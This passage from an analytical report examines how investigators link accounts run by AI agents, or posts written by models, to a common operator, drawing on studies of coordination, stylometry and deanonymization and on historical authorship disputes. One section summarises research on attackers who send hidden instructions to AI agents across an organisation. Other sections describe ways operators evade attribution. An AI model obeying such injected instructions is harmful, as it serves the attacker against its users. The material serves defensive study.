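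*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), another study of the same election, worked in the opposite order. Its researchers first identified accounts with coordinated behaviour and then checked their posts for AI text, so the evidence of coordination doesn't depend on the AI detector. They tuned the detector to miss some machine-written posts rather than risk wrongly flagging legitimate users, and its precision on test data was 0.87 to 0.97.

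### Common control or only automation?

Two studies of Moltbook reported very different shares of coordinated accounts. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, resembles Reddit, except that only AI agents can post and people take part through their agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,270 agents over nine days and found coordination signals in 3,734 of them, or 13.7%. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied 174,458 agents from January to March and labelled 115,232 of them, or 66.1%, as puppets. Each study counted an agent if it showed at least one of four signals.

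| Study | Signal | Number found | Must involve several accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same text under different names | 4,300 repeated texts | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two agents active in mostly the same ten-minute windows | 160 pairs | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Names that differ only by a number | 301 groups | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent replies to its own posts | 1,183 agents | No |
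| Lu, Meng and colleagues | Three or more posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 agents | No |
| Lu, Meng and colleagues | Near-identical posts by one agent or a group | 80,960 agents | No |
| Lu, Meng and colleagues | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 agents | No |
| Lu, Meng and colleagues | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 agents | Yes |

The 66.1% figure comes almost entirely from rules that flag rapid and repeated posting. Posts less than a second apart are good evidence that software is posting, but on Moltbook software posts everything. A single agent with a badly written script can trigger both rules without any connection to another agent. Only one rule in that study always involves several accounts, and it flagged 27 agents.

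Lu, Meng and colleagues calibrated each rule against accounts known to have a single operator. They also inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the labels correct. They regard 66.1% as a lower bound because their rule for repeated text misses paraphrases. That is reasonable for agents that post mechanically, but 66.1% isn't necessarily a lower bound for agents under common control, and the researchers had no ownership records to check whether it is.

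Requiring more signals doesn't solve the problem. Requiring two lowers the puppet share to 37.0%, but nearly all of those agents combined rapid posting with repetition, which a single faulty script can produce. Requiring three leaves only 32 agents, compared with 20 in Zhang and colleagues' data. The studies also covered different periods and populations, so the rules can't explain the whole gap between their headline figures.

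The rules in Zhang and colleagues' study are more relevant to coordination, except the one on self-replies. An agent that replies to itself gives no sign of a second account. If none of the 1,183 self-replying agents showed another signal, dropping that rule would reduce the total to 2,551 agents, or 9.4%.

Their largest case of identical posting is also ambiguous. Agents with 136 different names posted the same short block of code 2,411 times. The code was a command to create units of a cryptocurrency token, so separate owners who each wanted the token would probably have posted the same text. The 141 agents named "coalition_node_" followed by a number are much better evidence of coordination, because strangers seldom choose names that form a series. The two agents with the closest timing were both active in 61 of 64 ten-minute windows, which could mean that they have the same owner or that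 two owners' agents run on the same default schedule.

Ownership data would be more direct evidence. Of the 149,574 agents with profiles in Lu, Meng and colleagues' data, 35.2% had a verified account on X that indicated a human operator. If two agents are registered to the same person, no statistical test is needed to link them, though an operator who wanted to hide the link would register them separately.

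### Coordination that nobody scripted

Accounts can coordinate without a person having planned it. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, with ten agents promoting a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. Nobody told the ten how to coordinate. In one version they knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to propose strategies, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list.

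Better-informed agents interacted with one another more often, wrote more similar messages and matched more closely in what they reposted. Agents that knew their teammates coordinated almost as much as agents that held meetings. The network method looks for these patterns, so it should be able to find such a campaign even if its operator never writes a posting schedule. The experiment was small, with 50 agents and three runs of each version, and the agents had been told to make the hashtag spread, which pushed them towards similar posts.

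TeleTwin's ordinary channels also converged, although they had no shared goal. Four or more of them forwarded the same message in 3.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% on the real Telegram. Agents that run on the same model and read the same feed may therefore look coordinated even when their owners don't know each other.

### Starting from the effect

Because similar behaviour has so many explanations, an investigator can start with the damage instead. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) propose that a platform first look for distortion in outcomes such as a product's ratings, without seeing who contributed to them. The platform then checks which accounts keep appearing where it found distortion.

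Suppose a product's ratings from one to five stars normally divide into 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%. In a new batch of 20 reviews, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. To turn the normal pattern into the new one, ratings would have to move by 0.65 stars on average, a measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance. But any 20 honest reviews would differ from the normal pattern somewhat, by about 0.29 stars on average. Subtracting this leaves a distortion of 0.36. An account's score adds up the distortion of every batch it took part in:

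$$S_u = \sum_t a_{u,t}\, d_t$$

Here $a_{u,t}$ is the number of reviews by account $u$ in batch $t$, and $d_t$ is the batch's distortion. An account that wrote one review in each of six batches like this one would score about 2.2. An equally active account in six honest batches would score around zero, because honest batches fall below the expected difference about as much as they exceed it. Posting a lot does not by itself make an account suspicious.

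Guo and colleagues tested this by adding manipulated ratings from invented accounts to historical Amazon reviews. The AUC rose from 0.500 to 0.797 when they assigned the same manipulated ratings to accounts that each took part more often. They also compared each manipulating account with a copy that reviewed the same products at the same times without manipulation. The score distinguished them with an AUC of 0.744, while activity alone was no better than guessing. In a test with both kinds of coordination, combining the score with a measure of how often accounts appear together raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874.

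The method doesn't use the text, so rewording posts doesn't help the operator evade it. It does need a reliable baseline, and a product that suddenly gets worse will also produce unusual ratings. Guo and colleagues say that distortion alone does not establish coordination or intent. The method can also detect only campaigns large enough to change something the platform measures, and most of the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts that Two Six Technologies studied drew almost no response.

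The method also depends on operators reusing accounts, and Guo and colleagues exclude campaigns whose accounts are effectively free and disposable. Buying or building accounts has usually cost enough to make reuse worthwhile. If agents can open thousands of accounts, as a US security official said IntelEye's agents did, an operator could use each account only once, and no account's score would have time to grow.

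## Can writing show that two accounts have the same operator?

When an operator uses each account only once, there is little behaviour to compare, and the posts may be the only evidence of a link. This evidence can be strong when people write the posts themselves, because a person brings the same habits, interests and history to every account. But when a model writes the posts, unrelated operators can have the same style, and a single operator can use several different styles.

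*Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) defines a sockpuppet as any account whose user controls at least one other account during the same period. The definition depends on who controls the accounts, not on which model writes their text.

### Four combinations of model and operator

| Model | Operator | Example | What a style match would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | One person runs two personas on Claude | The accounts are linked, but the match comes mostly from Claude |
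| Same | Different | Two strangers both use Claude | The accounts are not linked, and the match comes from Claude |
| Different | Same | One person runs one persona on GPT and another on Gemini | A match is unlikely, so the comparison misses the link, unless a single model rewrote all the posts |
| Different | Different | One stranger uses Claude and another uses Kimi | The models resemble each other, perhaps because of distillation |

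An investigator sees only whether the styles match, and a match is possible in every row. Suppose that 40% of accounts posting machine text use GPT, and that an operator's second account uses the same model as the first 80% of the time. The investigator compares one GPT account with 1,000 others, one of which has the same operator. Even a classifier that identified models perfectly would find about 400 matches, of which at most one would be right. A match is only twice as likely when the accounts share an operator (80%) as when they don't (40%), a factor called the likelihood ratio.

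If the first account used a model that only 1% of accounts use, the likelihood ratio would be 80, and the investigator would find about 11 matches. Model attribution therefore helps link accounts mainly when the model is rare.

A model told to write like somebody else may still be recognizable. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), imitations of human authors by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast formed distinct clusters, separate from the human texts. These were the weaker imitators of the models tested, and a model that copies many of an author's own phrases may come much closer to the author's writing. Still, two strangers who ask GPT-5.2 for different characters may get posts that resemble each other more than either resembles a real person's writing.

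### Linking accounts that people write

The best results on human accounts come from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.

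Their method has four steps. A language model first extracts facts from each person's posts, such as their profession, city and interests. The software turns these summaries into embeddings and searches for the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model then picks the most likely match or returns no match, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks the choice. Finally, the researchers accept only matches above a confidence threshold, which they set to reach the precision they want.

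At 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the accounts, making about 445 correct links and four or five wrong ones. The embedding search alone found 4.4%. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages and gives rare ones more weight, found 0.1%.

The same approach did much worse when it had less information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. A model reduced the posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the method linked only 2.8% of the accounts, and the older method linked none. Recall was 1.2% for the nearly half of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 17.0% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

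A third test more closely resembles linking an abandoned account to its replacement. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and searched 10,000 later profiles for matches to 5,000 earlier ones. The method linked about a third of the earlier profiles at 99% precision.

These tests probably overestimate recall on people who are trying to hide. Someone who publicly links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile may reveal more than someone who keeps the two apart, and two halves of one account are naturally alike. Every search in the main tests also had a match to find. But Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one search in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their method would still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

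### Biography or style?

The signal in these experiments was almost entirely biographical. LinkedIn profiles list jobs and schools, so they contain little prose for a model to compare by style. In the split-account test, the researchers told the model to ignore sarcasm, swearing, informality and wordiness and look for lasting facts, such as a city or a profession. Lermen and colleagues describe meaning as their main signal, whereas stylometry treats a shared topic as a source of error. They suggest that future work could combine the two approaches.

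Style alone can also link people's accounts. In an early example, *Linking Alt Accounts* (2023), Jeff Kaufman trained a simple stylometric tool on half of the comments from two related forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and tested it on the other half. The tool consistently linked accounts and found at least one secret second account that Kaufman already knew about. Kaufman published no accuracy figures, to avoid exposing anyone.

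Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested a method of this kind, SALA, on news articles. SALA computes features such as word length, sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, then gives them to GPT-4.1, which judges whether two sets of writing have the same author. In each test, half of the articles came from the target journalists and half from others.

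| Journalists to recognise | Sample articles from each | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.827 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.363 |

When GPT-4.1 compared the writing without the computed features, it scored 0.681 for one journalist with 500 samples, so the features helped considerably. Few fake accounts have close to 500 articles to learn from. Without a list of suspects, SALA first had to search a database of journalists for candidates, and it then ranked the right author first for 7.8% of articles and among the top three for 15.6%. The signal is also easy to remove. Rewriting an article to avoid the features that had identified its author lowered the score for one journalist from 0.827 to 0.561, which Zhang and Zhang call nearly random.

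Recent chatbots can identify some people from their writing without being given samples of it. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), Kaufman gave three short unpublished passages to Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini, and all three correctly named the author of each passage. None identified the author of any of four college application drafts from 2003. Kaufman attributes this failure to a change in style, but the subject matter had changed too. One of the recognised passages was an email about the fans in a dance hall, a topic that is itself a strong clue.

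Desai and colleagues tried to measure how much of this recognition comes from content. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 new research papers and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. At least one of the two had written the paper 12% of the time, or 53% when Opus 5.5 had the title and abstract. When it read the full paper and guessed the author directly, it was right 76% of the time. The improvement from 53% to 76% includes the effect of style, but also of references and technical detail.

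Paraphrasing separates style from content more directly, because it is meant to change only the style. After Gemini 4 Argon rewrote private peer reviews, the share that Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed correctly fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. Style therefore seems to matter a lot, but models can still identify some writers from content alone.

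### What an invented persona would leave

A persona's biography is invented. If one operator creates a nurse in Ohio and a student in Atlanta, a method that compares biographical facts will correctly show that the accounts describe different people, and so will fail to link them. The method could still work if the operator lets their own personal details slip into several accounts, but posts written entirely by a model will contain few such details.

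Recognizing a writer from memory also fails, because it depends on how much of that person's writing the model saw in training. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 recent posts in a forum, but only 2% of comments by users who, like a new persona, had no earlier activity there.

A person's style also mostly disappears when a machine writes the text. Of the 1,559 public peer reviews in Desai and colleagues' test, the detector Pangram labelled 770 as AI-generated. The models identified the author of only 1% to 4% of these, while Opus 5.5 identified the author of 28% of the rest. Reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known, which could explain some of the gap.

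An operator can even give a persona somebody else's style. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, given only each username and the forum. The researchers then asked it who had written them. For accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real user 45% of the time. The test did not include human readers, but it shows that a style match could link a fake account to an unrelated real person.

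Kaufman recommends that people who want to stay anonymous ask a model to rephrase their comments in the style of the journalist Kelsey Piper. If many people did this, their accounts would all sound like Piper and like one another.

### When style points to the wrong attacker

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested what happens when writing style and operator don't match. They studied attacks on AI agents rather than social media posts, but the problem is similar. An attacker sends hidden instructions to several agents in one organisation, at different times and in different words. Each agent sees only one suspicious session, but a server that handles all the agents' traffic can compare the sessions and try to identify those from the same attacker.

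The researchers compare sessions by structure, style and timing. The structural comparison uses the sequence of tools that the agent called and how it recovered from errors, and the stylistic one uses short sequences of characters in the prompt. After calibration, the combined score gave 60% of the weight to structure, 40% to style and none to timing.

The main collection contained 2,000 artificial sessions, of which 300 belonged to campaigns. The combined score had an AUC of 0.818. But attackers there tended to keep one style, so a method could do well by recognising the style rather than the attacker.

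Park and colleagues therefore generated 120 new sessions in which every attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. They then compared only the hardest pairs, which were sessions by the same attacker in different styles (true links) and sessions by different attackers in the same style (false links). They ran this experiment once with the model Qwen writing the sessions and once with Gemini.

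| AUC | Main collection | Crossed styles, Qwen | Crossed styles, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 0.707 | 0.271 | 0.197 |
| Structure only | 0.784 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Combined | 0.818 | 0.599 | 0.572 |

Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.197 means that a true link scored above a false one only about 20% of the time. In about 80% of comparisons, two accounts with different operators looked more alike than two accounts run by the same attacker. The style score did detect which style instructions the attacker had used, but in these pairs style was misleading evidence of who ran the accounts.

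Reversing the style score would raise its AUC from 0.197 to 0.803, but only an investigator who already knew that the attackers were switching styles could do this safely. On the main collection, the reversed score would have an AUC of 0.293. Mixing style into the structural score lowered its AUC from 0.686 to 0.599 in one run and 0.572 in the other.

The researchers chose pairs for which style had to mislead, so the experiment does not measure how often it does so in practice. When they included all the pairs in the Qwen run, style alone scored 0.721. Style is a useful clue when operators don't think about it, but it misleads when they deliberately give their accounts different voices.

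The structural result is also less reassuring than it looks, because Park and colleagues assigned each invented attacker a preference for certain tools, so some structural habits were bound to persist. Real attackers can change tools. Even in the main collection, only two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs, out of nearly two million possible pairs, were true links. For social media accounts, the closest equivalent to structure is behaviour such as posting times and shared links.

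### Shared instructions

If one operator runs many personas on one model, the accounts may share the operator's instructions. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, looked for evidence of this by trying to determine whether two conversations came from chatbots with the same system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model before it talks to anyone.

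A second chatbot, called the detective, held ordinary conversations with the suspects on topics such as customer support and negotiation. The researchers trained ELECTRA, an older kind of language model, to read the suspects' side of two conversations and judge whether the prompts were the same. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. Both conversations in each test pair came from the same underlying model and covered the same topic, so ELECTRA could not rely on differences in model or topic.

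The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each suspect, 0.83 with five, and 0.94 with 50. In a smaller test, having GPT-4o mini paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by 0.10, which suggests that much of the signal came from what the chatbots said rather than how they worded it. Longer conversations also helped. When the detective's target was the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the AUC was 0.69 with only the first reply and 0.87 with the first three.

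The researchers also tested their method on conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. It recognised when two conversations involved the same scammer identity with an AUC of 0.96. Without the messages that scammers repeated word for word, the AUC fell to 0.81.

This is the most direct evidence that instructions leave a trace, but White and colleagues use a shared prompt as a stand-in for a shared operator. In the scam data, two conversations counted as a match if they came from the same identity, so the test did not measure whether different identities had the same operator. In the artificial data, GPT-5.2 wrote all the original prompts and the training labelled any two of them as different, so the method learned to separate characters that have a common author. If an operator wrote a new prompt for each of fifty personas, the method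 should identify fifty different agents, and it would treat two strangers who copied the same prompt from a website as one.

An operator who only rewords one prompt for each persona may be easier to catch. White and colleagues trained other classifiers to tell replies to a prompt from replies to altered versions of it. The classifiers recognised replies to a shortened summary of the prompt nearly 99% of the time, but their accuracy fell below 80% for a paraphrase. Personas with closely related instructions thus write more alike. Old posts are harder to judge than conversations, however, because an investigator cannot steer the topic or ask for another reply.

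### Recurring facts and errors

An operator may also give every persona the same source material, so the same unusual claim, mistranslation or wrong date could appear under several names. None of these experiments measured how well such repetition links model-written personas. Lermen and colleagues' method for extracting facts could be adapted to look for it, but it would have to ignore each persona's invented life and focus on the accounts' claims about the world.

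The main danger is mistaking a model's habit for an operator's. Desai and colleagues, who profiled models from different companies, report that Gemini tends to give the people it invents the same common names. Two accounts that quote an expert with the same made-up name may therefore both use Gemini but have different operators.

An investigator can test whether a shared mistake comes from the model. Suppose two accounts give the same wrong year for a protest. The investigator could ask the suspected model for 1,000 posts about the protest, in several voices. If 300 contain that wrong year, the shared mistake is weak evidence that the accounts have the same operator. If none do, the mistake probably came from something the operators gave the model, and the investigator would then have to find out whether a news article or a popular post had made it first.

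## What do earlier authorship disputes teach about stylistic evidence?

In disputes over human authors, analysts have long asked how often a clue would appear under each of two explanations. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) did this for the Federalist Papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of the essays, but 12 could have been by either Hamilton or Madison.

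### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Hamilton and Madison wrote very much alike, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively. Mosteller and Wallace therefore counted individual words, avoiding ones like "war" whose frequency depends on the subject. The frequency of function words varied less, and some of these words separated the two men well. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison used it about once per six thousand.

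To show how such counts become evidence, they use simplified rates. Suppose Hamilton writes "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. A 2,000-word essay should then contain the word 0.5 times on average if Hamilton wrote it and once if Madison did. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing exactly $x$ uses when the average is $\lambda$:

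$$P(x) = \frac{\lambda^x e^{-\lambda}}{x!}$$

The probability that an essay contains "also" four times is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did. Dividing the second number by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 in Madison's favour. If the words vary independently, the combined ratio is the product of the ratios for each word.

| Word | Uses in the essay | Expected from Hamilton | Expected from Madison | Likelihood ratio for Madison |
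|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.7 |
| an | 7 | 12 | 9 | 2.7 |
| because | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| All three | | | | about 24 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the evidence is useless, and a ratio below 1 favours the rival. The ratio does not give the odds that Madison wrote the essay, because those also depend on what else is known:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

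For a reader who thought Hamilton and Madison equally likely to have written a paper, four uses of "also" make the odds about 10 to 1 for Madison. A reader who was 99.9% sure of Hamilton should still favour him by about 100 to 1 after seeing the same evidence. Forensic scientists who work this way therefore report only the likelihood ratio, here about 10, and leave the initial odds to the court, which has heard the rest of the case.

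Many ordinary clues can together be strong evidence of authorship. Mikros gives the example of the Unabomber, whose manifesto shared twelve expressions with Ted Kaczynski's known writings, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". Many people use each of the twelve, but few use them all.

For their main analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose 30 words and estimated how often each man used them from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. The method attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. After they lowered the odds to allow for known weaknesses, the odds were 80 to 1 for the least certain essay, which they called weak evidence, and 800 to 1 for the next. One version of the method also picked the right man for all 98 texts of known authorship. However, they had estimated the word rates from those same texts, and they calculated that the odds on new text would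 be about 20 times smaller.

In their study of the disputed Federalist papers, Mosteller and Wallace did not believe the largest odds their formulas produced, which reached millions to one. Replacing the Poisson distribution with one that allowed for more variation changed the odds for one essay by a factor of 22,000. They also allowed for what they called "outrageous events", such as Madison heavily revising an essay that Hamilton had drafted. If such an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having happened, no count of function words can justify odds much above 1,000 to 1.

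### Who is on the list

Historians had already narrowed the disputed Federalist papers to two possible authors, Hamilton and Madison. In most disputes, someone has to draw up the list of candidates, and the analysis can't identify an author who was left off it.

In 2013 the Sunday Times received an anonymous tip on Twitter that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel credited to the unknown Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Patrick Juola of Duquesne University to compare the book's style with hers. *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (Juola, 2013) describes how he split the book into 11 sections and compared every section with one novel each by Rowling, Val McDermid, P.D. James and Ruth Rendell. The table shows how many sections were closest to each writer.

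| Feature compared | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| The 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sequences of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

McDermid came first on one test and tied for first on another, but only Rowling came first or second on all four. Juola estimates that a random author would do this one time in 16 if the tests were independent. Even if Rowling's own book were certain to pass, the likelihood ratio would be at most 16. It is probably lower, because a book that resembles Rowling's in its word pairs is likely to resemble it in other ways too. Among 1,000 novelists, about 60 would pass by luck. Juola's tests worked because the tip had already singled out Rowling. Peter Millican of Oxford University also found Rowling the closest match, according to *Little words help crack the Cuckoo's Calling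 case*. The newspaper asked Rowling's agent, and she confirmed it within a day. Juola writes that scholars could have argued over the same results for decades if the author were long dead.

Scholars argued for years over "A Funeral Elegy", a 1612 poem signed "W. S.". In 1989 the literary scholar Donald Foster saw a possibility, perhaps a strong one, that Shakespeare had written it. In *Review of A Funeral Elegy for Master William Peter*, Lawrence (1996) called the argument convincing. In 2002 Foster conceded that the French scholar G. D. Monsarrat had probably identified the real author, the dramatist John Ford.

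Foster's study had included Ford. Foster had considered every W. S. known to literary scholars and every published writer of memorial verse from 1570 to 1630, and had noticed how close Ford's style was to W. S.'s. But he took Ford for W. S.'s "most ardent imitator", because he thought Ford, who knew the dead man's family well, would not deceive them. He had also given weight to the fact that the poem's publisher had published Shakespeare's sonnets. Foster later wrote that he should have been more sceptical of this evidence from outside the text.

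Outside information led to the right answer for Galbraith and the wrong one for the elegy. One difference is that the Galbraith tip came from somebody who had learned the secret, whereas the poem's author chose to present the initials to readers. A fake account's biography is the same kind of evidence as the initials.

Some authorship disputes never end in a confession or concession. Stylistic analyses of the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, signed "Satoshi Nakamoto", have named different people, and nothing has settled which of them, if any, wrote it. Comparing a list of candidates always produces a closest match, so finding one doesn't show that the list included the real author.

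### Comparison text of the same kind

The person or people who posted as "Q" started the QAnon conspiracy movement on the forum 4chan in October 2017 and later moved to 8chan. In *Who could be behind QAnon?*, Cafiero and Camps (2023) compared the posts with writing by 13 candidates, identified largely from press investigations. They trained a classifier on sequences of three characters, and it was right more than 97% of the time on the candidates' own texts. They then ran it along Q's posts in date order, 1,000 words at a time.

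A man the paper calls Ron W. was by far the closest match for most of the posts. For the earliest ones, the answer depended on the comparison text. When the researchers included a book by another candidate, Paul F., he was clearly the closest match before the move to 8chan. When they left the book out, that lead disappeared. Without the book, the classifier had learned to recognise Paul F. mainly by the swear words and racist insults common in his forum posts, whereas with it, the classifier relied on ordinary words such as "he", "had" and "was".

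Cafiero and Camps have good reason to trust the larger collection more, since insults are a poor guide to a person's style in other settings. But their conclusion about the early posts therefore rests heavily on one book, which is very different from Q's short, cryptic messages. The material for other candidates was even less suitable. The classifier learned Michael F.'s style from a few grand, religious pieces, so it relied on fragments of "God" and "almighty" and tended to match him with any solemn patriotic passage.

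Another team, OrphAnalytics, separately concluded in 2020 that the posts probably had two authors, one after the other. The agreement makes a change of writer more credible, though both teams used three-character sequences and so could share an error. However, an examination of Q's pictures suggests one person, because it found that one camera had taken the original photos throughout and that most posts with pictures came from the same Asian time zone. The agreement also does not show that either writer was among the 13 candidates. Cafiero and Camps make their conclusion conditional on that, and the two men they named have denied being Q.

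### Error rates measured in advance

The 97% figure gave readers something to check, but English courts in the early 1990s heard stylistic evidence that had no measured error rate. It came from the cusum ("cumulative sum") technique, which Andrew Morton promoted as a way to find passages that a second person had inserted into a text. Holmes and Tweedie (1995), in *Forensic Stylometry*, describe how defence lawyers used the technique to argue that police had altered their clients' confessions. It played a vital part in Tommy McCrossen's successful appeal in London in July 1991, and lawyers used it again that year at trials in Leicester and Dublin.

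Morton claimed that everyone uses certain kinds of words, such as those that begin with a vowel, at a constant rate in speech and writing. To test a statement, the analyst goes through it sentence by sentence and keeps a running total of how far each sentence's length $w_r$ differs from the average $\bar{w}$:

$$C_i = \sum_{r=1}^{i} (w_r - \bar{w})$$

For sentences of 10, 20 and 30 words, the average is 20, and the running totals of the differences from it are −10, −10 and 0. The analyst plots these totals as a line, makes a second line in the same way from the number of words beginning with a vowel in each sentence, rescales it and lays it over the first. Where the lines separated, Morton concluded that someone else had written part of the text.

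The lines always return to zero, so they converge at the end. When Holmes and Tweedie halved the rate of vowel words in five sentences of a 25-sentence passage, the lines separated visibly if those sentences were near the beginning but almost coincided if they were the last five. Morton's rule was to call the rate constant if the widest gap between the lines was smaller than the distance between successive points on either line. But he judged this by eye, without any standard statistical measure, and Hardcastle, a critic of the method, pointed out that the largest step within a line usually reflects only the longest sentence in the text.

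The psychologist David Canter tested the technique in 1992, after courts had accepted it. He replaced the visual judgement with a statistical measure of how well the two lines agreed, and counted a text as mixed when the agreement fell below a set level. This flagged 48% of texts by a single author, but only 35% of texts he had assembled from several authors. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.35 divided by 0.48, or 0.73, so a flag was weak evidence against mixed authorship. Canter then had an assistant sympathetic to Morton's claims judge the charts by eye, without knowing where they came from. The assistant judged 62% to 68% of the charts in every group to be mixed, whoever had written the texts, which gives a ratio close to 1.

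The technique's basic assumption failed too. *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics* (Sanford et al., 1994) found that these habits vary as much within one person as between people, and that they differ between a person's speech and writing. Anyone could have run such tests before 1991, since texts by known authors were plentiful. Supporters had instead offered dozens of successful examples, but examples selected by supporters do not show how often a method fails.

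### What the analyst already knows

Morton and a colleague also applied the technique to *Sanditon*, a novel Jane Austen left unfinished and another writer completed. They reported an "irreconcilable" break at the point where Austen stopped. When Holmes and Tweedie charted Austen's last 23 sentences alone, Morton's rule indicated a change of author there too. The scale of Morton's published chart had made the gaps in Austen's section look smaller. Holmes and Tweedie suspect that knowing where Austen stopped influenced how Morton and his colleague read the chart.

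Honest analysts face the same risk, and urgency makes it worse. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) describes a 2004 call from London's anti-terrorism police, who said they had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he had written a certain document. Grant took the case and now believes he had compromised the analysis before it began. He lists recognizing this kind of bias as one of the three main changes in forensic science since DNA evidence arrived, along with proper validation and a new logic for stating the strength of evidence.

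An analyst needs to know the question but not the answer the client hopes for. The police could have given Grant the document and writings by several people, labelled only with letters. Juola knew whom the Sunday Times suspected, and the Q researchers worked from a list of publicly named suspects. This knowledge could not affect their computer programs' calculations, but people still chose the rival candidates, the texts and the features.

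### What courts ask

American federal courts apply the Daubert standard, which takes its name from a Supreme Court decision of 1993. The trial judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about, and Mikros lists the factors that judges consider:

- whether anyone can test the method;
- whether researchers have published it and their peers have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
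- whether standards control how experts apply it;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

The cusum technique would have had trouble with most of these in 1991. Foster, who testified in criminal cases after his work on the elegy, argues that courts have long demanded better evidence of authorship than literary journals do. By the courts' standard, he adds, there was too little evidence to attribute the elegy to Shakespeare, and there is too little to attribute it to Ford.

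Mikros concludes that current AI-text detectors often fail Daubert-style requirements because they make more errors with some groups of writers than others and are easy to evade. These requirements apply only in some courts, however, and a platform can close an account or a university can discipline a student on much weaker evidence.

### Which conditions hold for language models?

The great advantage of studying models is that investigators can request new writing samples, which was impossible with Madison. They can ask Claude for 10,000 posts on the same subject, in the same language and at the same length as the disputed ones. That largely solves the problem that Paul F.'s book caused, but only while the provider still offers the relevant version. It does not work for a fine-tuned model on somebody's private computer, and investigators also have to guess the prompt.

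Candidate sources are harder to list for language models than for the Federalist Papers. Mosteller and Wallace had two fixed candidates, Hamilton and Madison, and the words they used as evidence distinguished the two men in essays written over a quarter of a century. Companies release new language models every few months, and private users make their own variants. A classifier whose candidates don't include the true source may still confidently pick one of them, as ATLAS did with Grok and Kimi.

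Measured error rates also go out of date as new models are released. Mikros recommends that experts name the model versions their claims cover and keep their test collections current. Grant argues for testing the whole procedure used for a particular kind of question, rather than a general system. For a covert campaign, that would mean measuring errors on short posts in the campaign's language, generated by models available at the time and edited the way its operators probably edited theirs.

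The ATLAS results described earlier show that a high detection rate can still be weak evidence. In its hardest test, ATLAS labeled more than 92% of Claude's texts as Claude's, but also 52.5% of Gemini's and 24.2% of GPT's. A "Claude" label therefore has a likelihood ratio of less than 2 against Gemini and about 4 against GPT. Mosteller and Wallace thought odds of 80 to 1 were weak. An investigator could get a higher ratio by multiplying the ratios from many posts, but those ratios may not be independent.

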